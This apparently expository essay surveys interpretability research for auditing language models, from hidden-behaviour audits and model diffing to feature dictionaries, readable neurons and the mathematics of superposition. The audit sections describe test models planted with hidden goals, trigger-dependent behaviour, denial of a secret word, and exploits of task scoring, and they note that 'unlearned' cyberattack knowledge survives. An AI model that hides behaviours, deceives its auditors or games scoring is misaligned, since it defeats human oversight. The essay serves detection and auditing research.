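An AI agent acted as the auditor and investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to just over 50%, also without looking inside the model. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them all, and gave the auditor the results.

Interpretability tools helped less overall but made a large difference in a few cases. Ordinary conversation never exposed the opposition to AI regulation in some of the models. But when the auditor was shown the sparse autoencoder features most active on 50 unremarkable prompts, they included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". The auditor used these to guess what the hidden behavior might be, then wrote questions to confirm it. The dictionary of features was incomplete, but it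 gave the auditor a useful lead, which is what pragmatists want from it, and the auditor didn't need to know what else it had missed.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. Agents often tried a good tool five or ten times, then went back to chatting with the model. Some followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an ordinary quirk. A tool's score when tested on its own can therefore overstate how much it helps an audit.

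The success rates are also generous because the auditor could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate every guess without knowing whether any was correct.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors can narrow the search if they have a copy of the model from before the suspect training. They can then look for what changed between the two versions, which researchers call model diffing. Anthropic compares this to the way programmers review a software update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of all million lines of code.

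The weight changes that plant a behaviour in a model can be very concentrated. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original model's weights from the modified model's and keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of differences. This isolates the planted behaviour in models from AuditBench. A second method in the paper amplifies the differences between the two models' predictions. It can expose words that the modified model is more likely to produce than the original but still almost never does.

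Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, make the comparison neuron by neuron. An MLP neuron always adds the same pattern to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is, so an auditor can describe it by the text that activates it and the words its pattern makes more likely. In a companion paper, they argue that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) seems to reuse neurons that already had settled roles. If so, descriptions made from the original model should still apply after fine-tuning, and the neurons whose activity changed should indicate what the model learned.

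They tested this on 68 fine-tuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 did not. Some of the 58 held false beliefs or exploited flaws in how a task is scored. Others gave hints about a secret word but denied it even when someone guessed correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model three times with each set of tools. The success rates on the 58 models come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

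| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and pushing the model along the main direction in which fine-tuning had changed it | 61% |
| Both of these, and descriptions of neurons | 75% |

More than half of the improvement came from pushing the model along one direction, which doesn't require understanding that direction. The neuron descriptions then added 14 percentage points. Even with all the tools, a quarter of the audits failed. The percentages also leave out the ten clean models, so they don't show how often the auditor would flag a harmless model.

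Segerie predicted that a dictionary built without a secret trigger would miss the hidden behaviour. One of the 58 models was trained to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the prompts in the audit mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron descriptions still identified it all three times. However, this auditor could compare the model with a version that lacked the behaviour, an advantage Segerie didn't consider.

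Shone and Dunlap also tried using neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons need no labels or extra training, so an auditor can use them for a problem that nobody has collected examples of. When examples exist, the auditor should probably train a classifier.

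### Knowledge that unlearning left behind

Developers sometimes use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check the result with an exam. Shone and Dunlap studied 23 models that had undergone unlearning. Some scored close to 25% on the exam's 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, about the same as random guessing.

The researchers then compared the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it to choose A, B, C or D. For 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

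Examining the neurons helped explain how the knowledge could survive. With some methods, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption in the model's computation. With others, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was suppressed just before the output. 新智元 reports that each model had about 460,000 neurons, and that in several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

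This is strong evidence that a low exam score doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge. The most direct evidence came from output probabilities and required no explanation of any mechanism, which fits the pragmatists' advice to try simple methods first. The check can't establish that the knowledge is gone from the other nine models. Their correct answers no longer ranked first on most questions, but a different test might still recover them.

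### Why planted problems are a poor measure of what audits miss

The 75% success rate implies that an audit of this kind would miss about a quarter of real problems only if real problems are as easy to find as planted ones. Software testers make the same assumption when they use a method called error seeding. They plant 100 bugs in a program and search it. If they find 75 of the planted bugs and six others, they estimate that the program had eight bugs of its own, so two remain. But if testers find only 10% of the real bugs, then finding six suggests that there were about 60, and about 54 remain.

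The same assumption determines how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden problem, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 75% of such problems, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.7%. If it catches only 10% of them, the chance is still about 9%. An auditor can't use results on planted problems to determine which catch rate applies.

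Real problems are probably harder to find than planted ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. A problem that develops during a long and varied training run may not leave such a concentrated trace. If the problem arose during the model's initial training, there may also be no clean version to compare the model with. And people who plant a behaviour choose one they can describe, so they know what a correct answer looks like.

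AuditBench gives direct evidence that detection rates don't carry over from one setting to another. The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find when the researchers had planted them with made-up documents than with example conversations, so nobody should assume that a rate measured on planted behaviours holds for a behaviour that no one planted. The DeepMind team considers purpose-built test models too artificial to be a dependable setting for research, although it values some of the projects that use them.

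Planting more problems would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't fix this. To be 95% confident that an audit misses fewer than one problem in 1,000, which is roughly Nanda's standard, auditors would have to find about 3,000 planted problems without missing any. Even then, the result would apply only to problems like the planted ones. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety, and a high benchmark score could easily produce it.

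How far an audit can go beyond finding particular problems depends on five questions, and the four views differ on the answers. The first is whether language models have natural parts that a feature list or a decomposition of the weights could recover. The second is how much mechanisms interfere with one another when they share weights. The third is whether circuits that researchers found one task at a time fit together. The fourth is how much of the model the explanations leave out. The fifth is what anyone can prove about a whole network from its mechanisms.

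## Do language models have natural parts?

Researchers can combine two explanations of a network only if both describe it in terms of the same parts. Suppose one researcher uses a dictionary with an entry for "French recipe" to explain how a model handles French text, and another uses a dictionary with separate entries for "French" and "cooking" to explain how it handles cooking. Both may be right, but nobody can compare their explanations to see which mechanisms they share, because the second dictionary has no entry for "French recipe".

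*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. If the set is unique, two auditors who work separately will find the same parts, but an audit needs more than that agreement. If the set is complete, nothing is missing. If it is atomic, no part is a combination of smaller ones, so the number of parts doesn't depend on where the researchers stopped dividing.

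Researchers might not need a single natural set of parts just to combine their explanations of separate circuits. Several sets would work if researchers could convert exactly between them. A surveyor, for example, can combine measurements of a field in latitude and longitude with distances from a corner post by converting one into the other.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, for the same layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well the result reproduced the model's activations. An entry that lowered the error held information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised it duplicated information already there.

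Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, but training a larger one could fix that.

But the bigger dictionaries had a different fault, which was that their directions could be split into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rewrite each of the 49,152 directions in one dictionary as a sum of a few simpler directions. The direction for Albert Einstein was split into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check that the splits made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the pieces and asked which of five directions they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

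Many entries in the larger dictionary are therefore not atomic, much as Smith had predicted with his coloured shapes. However, the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so "Einstein" is probably more than the sum of its pieces. The study also covered only two language models and no dictionary close in size to the one for Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper leaves open whether canonical parts exist and recommends that researchers choose a dictionary's size to suit the task.

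Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones. Splitting the base64 entry into three was useful because the three entries picked out real differences in the text. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with no such differences to find. The data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the right number of features was two. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries had a lower combined penalty for error and activity than the best two-entry dictionary. A split is therefore weak evidence that the model makes the distinction.

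### Entries that miss part of their concept

Dictionaries can also fail through absorption, in which a narrow entry takes over part of what a broader entry should represent. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions. Both features are present whenever the model reads "short", so an accurate dictionary uses both entries. Another dictionary could reproduce the activations just as exactly by including both directions in the "short" entry and keeping the "starts with S" entry off for that word.

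The usual training penalty favours the second dictionary for the same reason it favours a single "red circle" entry. The second dictionary's "starts with S" entry works on "sun" and "silver" but misses "short", and this exception doesn't show up in the reconstruction error.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports this case in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The entry for words beginning with S generally detected them well but stayed off for "short". According to Shi and colleagues, switching off the separate "short" entry lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the wrong ones, by more than 6, while switching off any other entry changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, the average rate of absorption reached about 35%, and it was higher in dictionaries that were wider or used fewer entries at a time. These rates come from a single task,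 spelling, and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

If the same thing happens with more important concepts, an inactive "deception" entry would be poor evidence of honesty, because it could stay inactive during kinds of deception that have their own entries.

Changing the size of the dictionary doesn't remove these faults. A dictionary with too few entries tends to merge features that often occur together. In a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries for two small models, widening them from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries improved the reconstructions and made the entries easier to describe, but it also made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka.

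### Different lists from the same data

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to partly different entries, even with the same model and data. As with the weight pieces of Bushnaq and colleagues, some of these differences may be harmless. One dictionary might describe a plane with entries that point north, east, south and west, and another with entries that point northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. The lists share no entries, but either can describe every point in the plane. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which separate runs found the same spaces but different directions within them. In such cases an auditor could compare the spaces, but would first have to work out which entries belong together.

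*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether dictionaries need to learn their directions to score well. In one version, the researchers froze the directions at their random starting values and trained only the remaining numbers. Language models could predict when the frozen dictionary's entries would be active almost as well as they could for an ordinary dictionary (0.87 versus 0.90). On a test of editing what a model knows, the frozen dictionary scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that a dictionary has found parts that the model uses.

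Other tests do separate real dictionaries from meaningless ones. A network trained on chess games has to keep track of the board, so researchers know what its dictionary should contain. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1 for covering properties of the board, while dictionaries built from an untrained network scored 0.11. Linear probes, which researchers train separately for each property, scored 0.98. The dictionaries captured some of what the network had learned about the board but missed much of it.

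### Parts with more than one dimension

Some of these failures may come from assuming that every part is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They count a feature as irreducible only if no choice of axes divides it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A location is better described as two features, because latitude and longitude can vary independently. Dog breeds never occur together in the same dog, so each can have its own direction.

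The days of the week nearly meet this definition. By grouping dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, the team found that GPT-2 and a larger model, Mistral 7B, arrange the days in order around a circle. They found another circle for the months. A circle suits calendar arithmetic. Adding four days to Saturday, for example, means moving four sevenths of the way around, to Wednesday. When the team altered these representations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the results supported the idea that the models use the circles to calculate.

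A dictionary could describe the circle with seven correctly labelled entries, one for each day. From this list, a reader could learn that the model represents the days, but not how it adds them. The useful part here is the plane containing the circle, and the entries are points along that circle.

Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that most interpretability work could adapt to features like this with little change, but that they would be far more worried if representations were not linear. In a linear representation, adding two features' patterns together represents both features, and scaling up a pattern represents the same feature more strongly.

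In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found exceptions to both rules. Adding one steering vector at four different strengths pushed a language model towards four different tasks. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they may be unlike anything the model produces on ordinary text. The exceptions still show that we can't assume we know what two directions do together from what each does separately.

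### The classic examples of confusing neurons

Neurons have an obvious advantage over dictionary entries because everyone who examines the same model finds the same neurons. An MLP's output is also exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus at most a constant, so splitting it into neurons leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to dictionaries because the neurons seemed impossible to interpret.

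Cammarata helped establish that view and now argues it was mistaken. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron actually detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report on Cammarata's essay. Fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, and round shapes suppress it.

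Researchers had studied such neurons by generating the image that activated each one most. The network's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the generated images contained whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. The newer method keeps the generated images closer to real ones and also examines what suppresses the neuron.

In the second example, a car detector seemed to spread its signal across several dog neurons. Researchers took this as evidence that the network was storing the car signal there to save space. That explanation requires later neurons to recover the car signal from the combination, and Cammarata reports that none do. The supposed dog neurons detect whether something symmetrical is facing the camera, which helps recognise both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that fits the storage explanation.

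InceptionV1's last layer had seemed especially hard to understand because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The result held across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Smaller networks used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

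In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. 高 reports that all ten neurons were readable, though they should have been hard to interpret if a shortage of neurons leads to superposition. One curve-and-ring neuron did work that about ten separate curve detectors had done before.

This experiment is weaker evidence about language models than it may appear. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored extra features in superposition only when those features were rare, whereas curves appear in nearly every photograph. A language model must store many facts that it needs perhaps once in a million tokens, and superposition should be most useful for storing these.

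### One main job for most neurons?

Cammarata also examined language models. A neuron's activation in a modern model can be positive or negative, and the two can mean different things, so the essay treats them as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

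The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated until the researchers noticed that the next word was "boat". Their software had missed this because it only looked at earlier text. Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise.

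Cammarata thinks many of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that first detects one feature comes, during training, to detect related features, and then features related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

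Cammarata observed neurons during training, which is better evidence for this account than inventing a link afterwards, since people can connect almost any two things in a few steps. But even a history that makes sense may not help an auditor much. Someone who knew that a neuron detected "iy" and "diy" might guess that it would next detect "do it yourself", hardware shops, or other three-letter abbreviations. The auditor needs a description that predicts what the neuron will do on text nobody has tried.

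### Predicting neurons from descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions in this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

The team first checked how many neurons mattered on a given token. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were still polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that was occasionally used for tornadoes.

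AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model had to predict the neuron's behaviour from the description alone. It could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers replaced strong activations with values predicted from the description. This restored 73% of the recoverable performance lost by switching the neuron off. The descriptions also helped to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which required going beyond the examples.

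Random text inflates the 95% figure, because most such text will have nothing to do with the neuron. Even 95% accuracy would be too low for a search. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the description is wrong about 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones, it will produce about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether neurons also make good parts for circuits. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". About 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing every other MLP neuron's activation with its average barely changed the preference, while replacing those 200 nearly removed it.

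Circuits built from a sparse autoencoder's entries were no smaller than circuits built from neurons. Earlier studies had made neurons look worse because they measured the MLP's output, after its second matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence removed the remaining difference in size. The main test used simple sentences built from four templates, so it doesn't show that every behaviour has such a small circuit.

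Part of the old disagreement comes from judging a neuron by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common except their answers, John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

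Evidence for readable neurons comes from three organisations (Goodfire, Anthropic and Transluce) and several families of models. It is strong enough to reject the claim that most neurons are meaningless mixtures, but it is less clear whether each neuron has only one meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept also respond to others, but usually at different strengths. If this holds widely, it may be best for auditors to label a range of a neuron's activation rather than the whole neuron.

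### Larger models use more neurons

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement from Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, the study measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In four families of ordinary models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

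| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But someone who wants to know how the parts interact has to deal with the number of neurons. There are about 100 million possible pairs among 14,000 neurons and about 41 billion among 286,000, roughly 400 times as many.

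The study also found that when Tigges and colleagues reported keeping 7.8% of their model's active neurons, they left out a shared expert, which processes every token and which they did not prune. Including it raises the figure to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens.

The author is pseudonymous and was publishing on the forum for the first time, so these numbers deserve some caution until someone else reproduces them. That is easy to do because the measurement is simple and the models are public. The results don't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a model can use many neurons that each have one job. The same author plans a separate test of that claim.

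In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous writer, testingthewaters (2026), points out that the choice of texts in these studies could determine the results. The writer suggests testing new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around safeguards. An auditor is more interested in such inputs than in typical web pages.

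### What readable neurons leave unsolved

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a list of neurons would leave out some of a model's parts. Attention layers have no MLP neurons, and a single mechanism there can spread over several heads. Knowing what a part does also may not reveal what the model is using it for. The same activity in the John neuron can help answer a question about the Bible or one about breaking into a computer, and we can tell which only from the other active neurons.

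Facts are a similar case. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow what was happening. But no single neuron holds the fact, so an auditor could not look it up in a list of neurons.

The neurons also have to share the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 MLP neurons but a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so most of the patterns the neurons write must overlap with others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but little or none in the neurons. One reason is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise for the network to work. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could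 be right about neurons without having shown that language models are free of superposition.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect set of features, the connections between them would pass through the crowded residual stream, so some of the weights could be interference. Readable neurons would therefore remove only the first obstacle to combining explanations, which is finding parts that people can describe and agree on. Researchers would still have to find out which connections between those parts matter.

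### How to test a choice of parts

Most tests so far score parts by how easy they are to describe or how few of them a task needs. The frozen dictionaries show that arbitrary directions can do well on some of these tests. A better test for an audit would check whether explanations built from the parts predict what happens when the parts work together.

For example, one team could explain how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and another how it chooses between "his" and "her". Each would use only data from its own task. Before running the model, the teams would combine their explanations to predict how it completes sentences that need both skills, such as "The princess that the guards admire has lost". They would also predict the effect of removing parts from both explanations at once. They could repeat this with neurons, dictionary entries and weight pieces from the same model,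 and with random directions for comparison. Vigouroux and Sharkey's joint run on two Python prompts is a step towards such a test, but it mainly compared lists of pieces.

The teams should include the unusual inputs that testingthewaters mentions, and should retrain the dictionaries and weight pieces from new starting points. If retraining changed the lists but the predictions stayed accurate, uniqueness would matter less than Leask and colleagues' definition suggests. A model trained on a board game would be a useful second subject, because researchers know what it has to keep track of.

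If several sets of parts predicted the combined behaviour equally well, it would hardly matter which one was natural, and auditors could use whichever was easiest to search. If a set predicted each task well but failed to predict the combined behaviour, better labels would not help, and researchers would have to study how the mechanisms affect one another.

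## How much do mechanisms that share weights disturb one another?

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and stores a million features, each along a random direction. Two of these directions typically overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Reading one feature while another is active at strength 1 therefore gives an error of about 0.03, compared with a signal of 1 when the feature being read is present.

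With 50 other features active, the total disturbance depends on the signs of the overlaps. If the signs are random, most of the disturbance cancels and the total is typically √50 × 0.032, or about 0.22. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the total is 50 × 0.032, or 1.6.

Given the first number, a neuron that responds to any reading above 0.5 would mistake an absent feature for a present one about 1% of the time, so an explanation that ignores the other 50 features would usually predict the neuron correctly. A guarantee is harder to give because it must also cover the inputs that produce the second number, a disturbance of 1.6, which is larger than the signal.

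The typical figure is also less comforting when a network reads many features at once. 

*The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that typical interference determines how reliable one decision is, but a layer makes many decisions from the same activations. If a million neurons each look for a different feature, an error rate of about 1% would produce about 13,000 false detections per input. The largest of the million disturbances would be about 1.1, even with random signs.

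Someone who chooses the input could cause more interference. If they could activate any 50 of the million features, they would pick the 50 that overlap most with their target. Each would overlap by about 0.13, for a total of about 6.5. Real text doesn't allow every combination of features, so a language model may be harder to disturb.

Spreading a network's directions out more evenly can't remove the overlap between them. For a million directions in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least 0.001, according to a bound that Shi and colleagues review, and random directions already average 0.001. A network can only vary which features overlap. For example, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues placed features that often occurred together at right angles, so that those features did not overlap.

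### Reading features back

How wide a layer has to be depends on who reads the features and how reliable the reading must be. Suppose a layer stores N features, of which at most k are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied a single linear map that has to read every feature to within a fixed error, whichever k features are active. They proved that a width of about k² log N is enough, and that no design can do much better. (Their proof of the second part requires k to be small, at most of the order of log N.)

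The required width is much smaller if the reading only has to work on a given input with high probability. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) showed that a width of about k log N is then enough for a linear reading. Compressed sensing, a third option, searches for the shortest list of active features that accounts for the activations. With suitable feature directions, it recovers every combination exactly at a width of about k log(N/k).

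For 50 active features out of a million, the formulas give these widths. They leave out constant factors, so only the comparison means anything.

| How the features are read | What must be right | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of active features | 35,000 |
| One linear map | A given combination, with high probability | 700 |
| Search for the shortest list | Every combination of active features | 500 |

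A linear readout needs a layer about 50 times wider to be always right than to be usually right. An auditor with enough computing power could use the search instead and read the features exactly. But a neuron can't run such a search, so interference can affect what the network does even when the auditor reads every feature exactly.

### Computing costs more than storing

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a network computes with its features rather than only storing them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, they designed a layer that computes, for every pair of on-or-off features, whether both are on.

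Each neuron in their design adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds only if at least two of its features are on. The network computes whether A and B are both on by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Suppose each neuron is connected to a tenth of the features, and A and C are on but B is off. Of the neurons connected to A and B, only the one in ten also connected to C respond, so the average is 0.1, close to the correct answer of 0. If A and B are on and C is off, the average is 1.

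Each neuron in this design is shared by a great many pairs of features. The design still works because few features are active at once and the accidental responses average out. It needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs. For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the square root of the total number of features, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition.

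These results are about very large networks, and Shi and colleagues show that we may learn little from them about real ones. When each input feature has its own dimension, the required width is proportional to the eighth power of log N. For a million features, that factor alone is about 25 billion.

Hänni and colleagues also sketched a proof for computations with many steps. Their network alternates between layers that compute and layers that clean up the accumulated errors. It gives the right answer on all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but an auditor would still have to consider the inputs where it fails.

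Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on any such design by counting the information its weights must hold. Suppose a network must be able to produce 1,000 outputs in any order, depending on how its weights are set. There are 1,000! possible orders, so the weights must hold about 8,500 bits to specify one. In general, M outputs need on the order of M log M weights.

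A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most about n²/log n features, which is on the order of 100,000 for 1,000 neurons. The number of features it can store is much larger and grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also gave a design that comes close to this limit on computation when at most two input features are active.

The limit assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision for each weight. It also applies to designs that must be able to carry out any task in a large family, so a network built for one task may need fewer weights. Under those conditions, the limit is mildly encouraging for auditors, because the number of weights in a model limits how many separate operations it can perform, even though it might represent an astronomical number of things.

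### Many small networks inside a large one

Checking whether two features are both on is a very simple mechanism. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) considered larger mechanisms, asking how many small networks, each with several layers and its own task, could fit inside one large network. They copied each neuron of a small network onto several neurons of the large one and averaged the copies, so that a few conflicts with other tasks would do little harm. They found that the number of small networks that fit is proportional to the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons.

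That conclusion still holds, but the calculation of how errors spread from layer to layer was wrong. The errors grow too quickly in the original design. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the 2025 correction, uses a different design in which a neuron from one small network and a neuron from another share at most one neuron of the large network.

The main error arises when active circuits leak a little into inactive ones that share their neurons, and this leakage returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. The error first appears in the second layer, so it can't be seen in experiments on one-layer networks.

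Suppose the large network has 10,000 neurons per layer, each circuit needs 10 of them, and five circuits are active at a time. If every circuit had its own neurons, 1,000 circuits would fit. With 4,000 circuits sharing neurons and nothing to suppress the noise, the error would double at each layer and be about 1,000 times larger after ten layers.

The corrected design suppresses the noise by using the flat part of the ReLU. An inactive circuit's neurons stay at zero as long as the leakage into them is small, so they pass nothing on. Noise can then travel only through neurons that an active circuit is using. The error still grows, but in proportion to the square root of the number of layers. These are the typical errors that the formula gives, without constant factors, for a signal of 1:

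| Number of circuits | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 40,000 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.8 |

According to the correction's estimate, fewer than 5,000 circuits of this size would fit if the error must stay below the signal on every input. This estimate isn't a proof, because it treats the errors as nearly independent random draws. The authors note that errors can add up systematically if several circuits do similar things, as many circuits in real models presumably do.

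The design also assumes that inactive circuits tolerate some noise and that the weights of different circuits are unrelated. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the design with hand-written weights for many small circuits that rotate pairs of numbers. According to a comment on that post, the design works when the number of circuits is below about 0.004 times the square of the ratio between the two widths. In the example above, the ratio is 1,000, so the limit is about 4,000 circuits. If the ratio were below about 250, the limit would be lower than the number of circuits that fit without sharing weights.

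Each circuit should use only a small fraction of the neurons, because any neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through. This prediction would help auditors if it holds for real models. In a preliminary experiment, one of the authors trained single-layer toy networks, whose circuits spread widely over the neurons. When the author added noise to the inputs to imitate what a later layer receives, the circuits used fewer neurons.

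### Do trained networks do this?

These designs show what weights could do but not whether training finds such weights, and the best-known example turned out to be misleading.

Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 features. The obvious solution is to handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the rest. Their network had a lower error than this solution would, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

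Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network's inputs passed through a random embedding that mixed them slightly, so training rewarded the network for reproducing the mixture as well as for computing the 100 functions. Up to a point, more mixing gave a bigger advantage. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. When they took a network trained with the mixing and continued training it without, its error went straight back to that of the obvious solution.

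A month later, one of the same researchers reported a network that probably does compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed how training penalised errors. The usual penalty is the square of the error. For two features, errors of 0 and 1 give a lower total penalty (1) than two errors of 0.75 (1.13), so training favours ignoring one feature. With the fourth power, the first pair still totals 1 but the second totals only 0.63, so training favours sharing the network between both features.

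Shi and colleagues report that each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried, but the outputs were only about 81% of the correct size.

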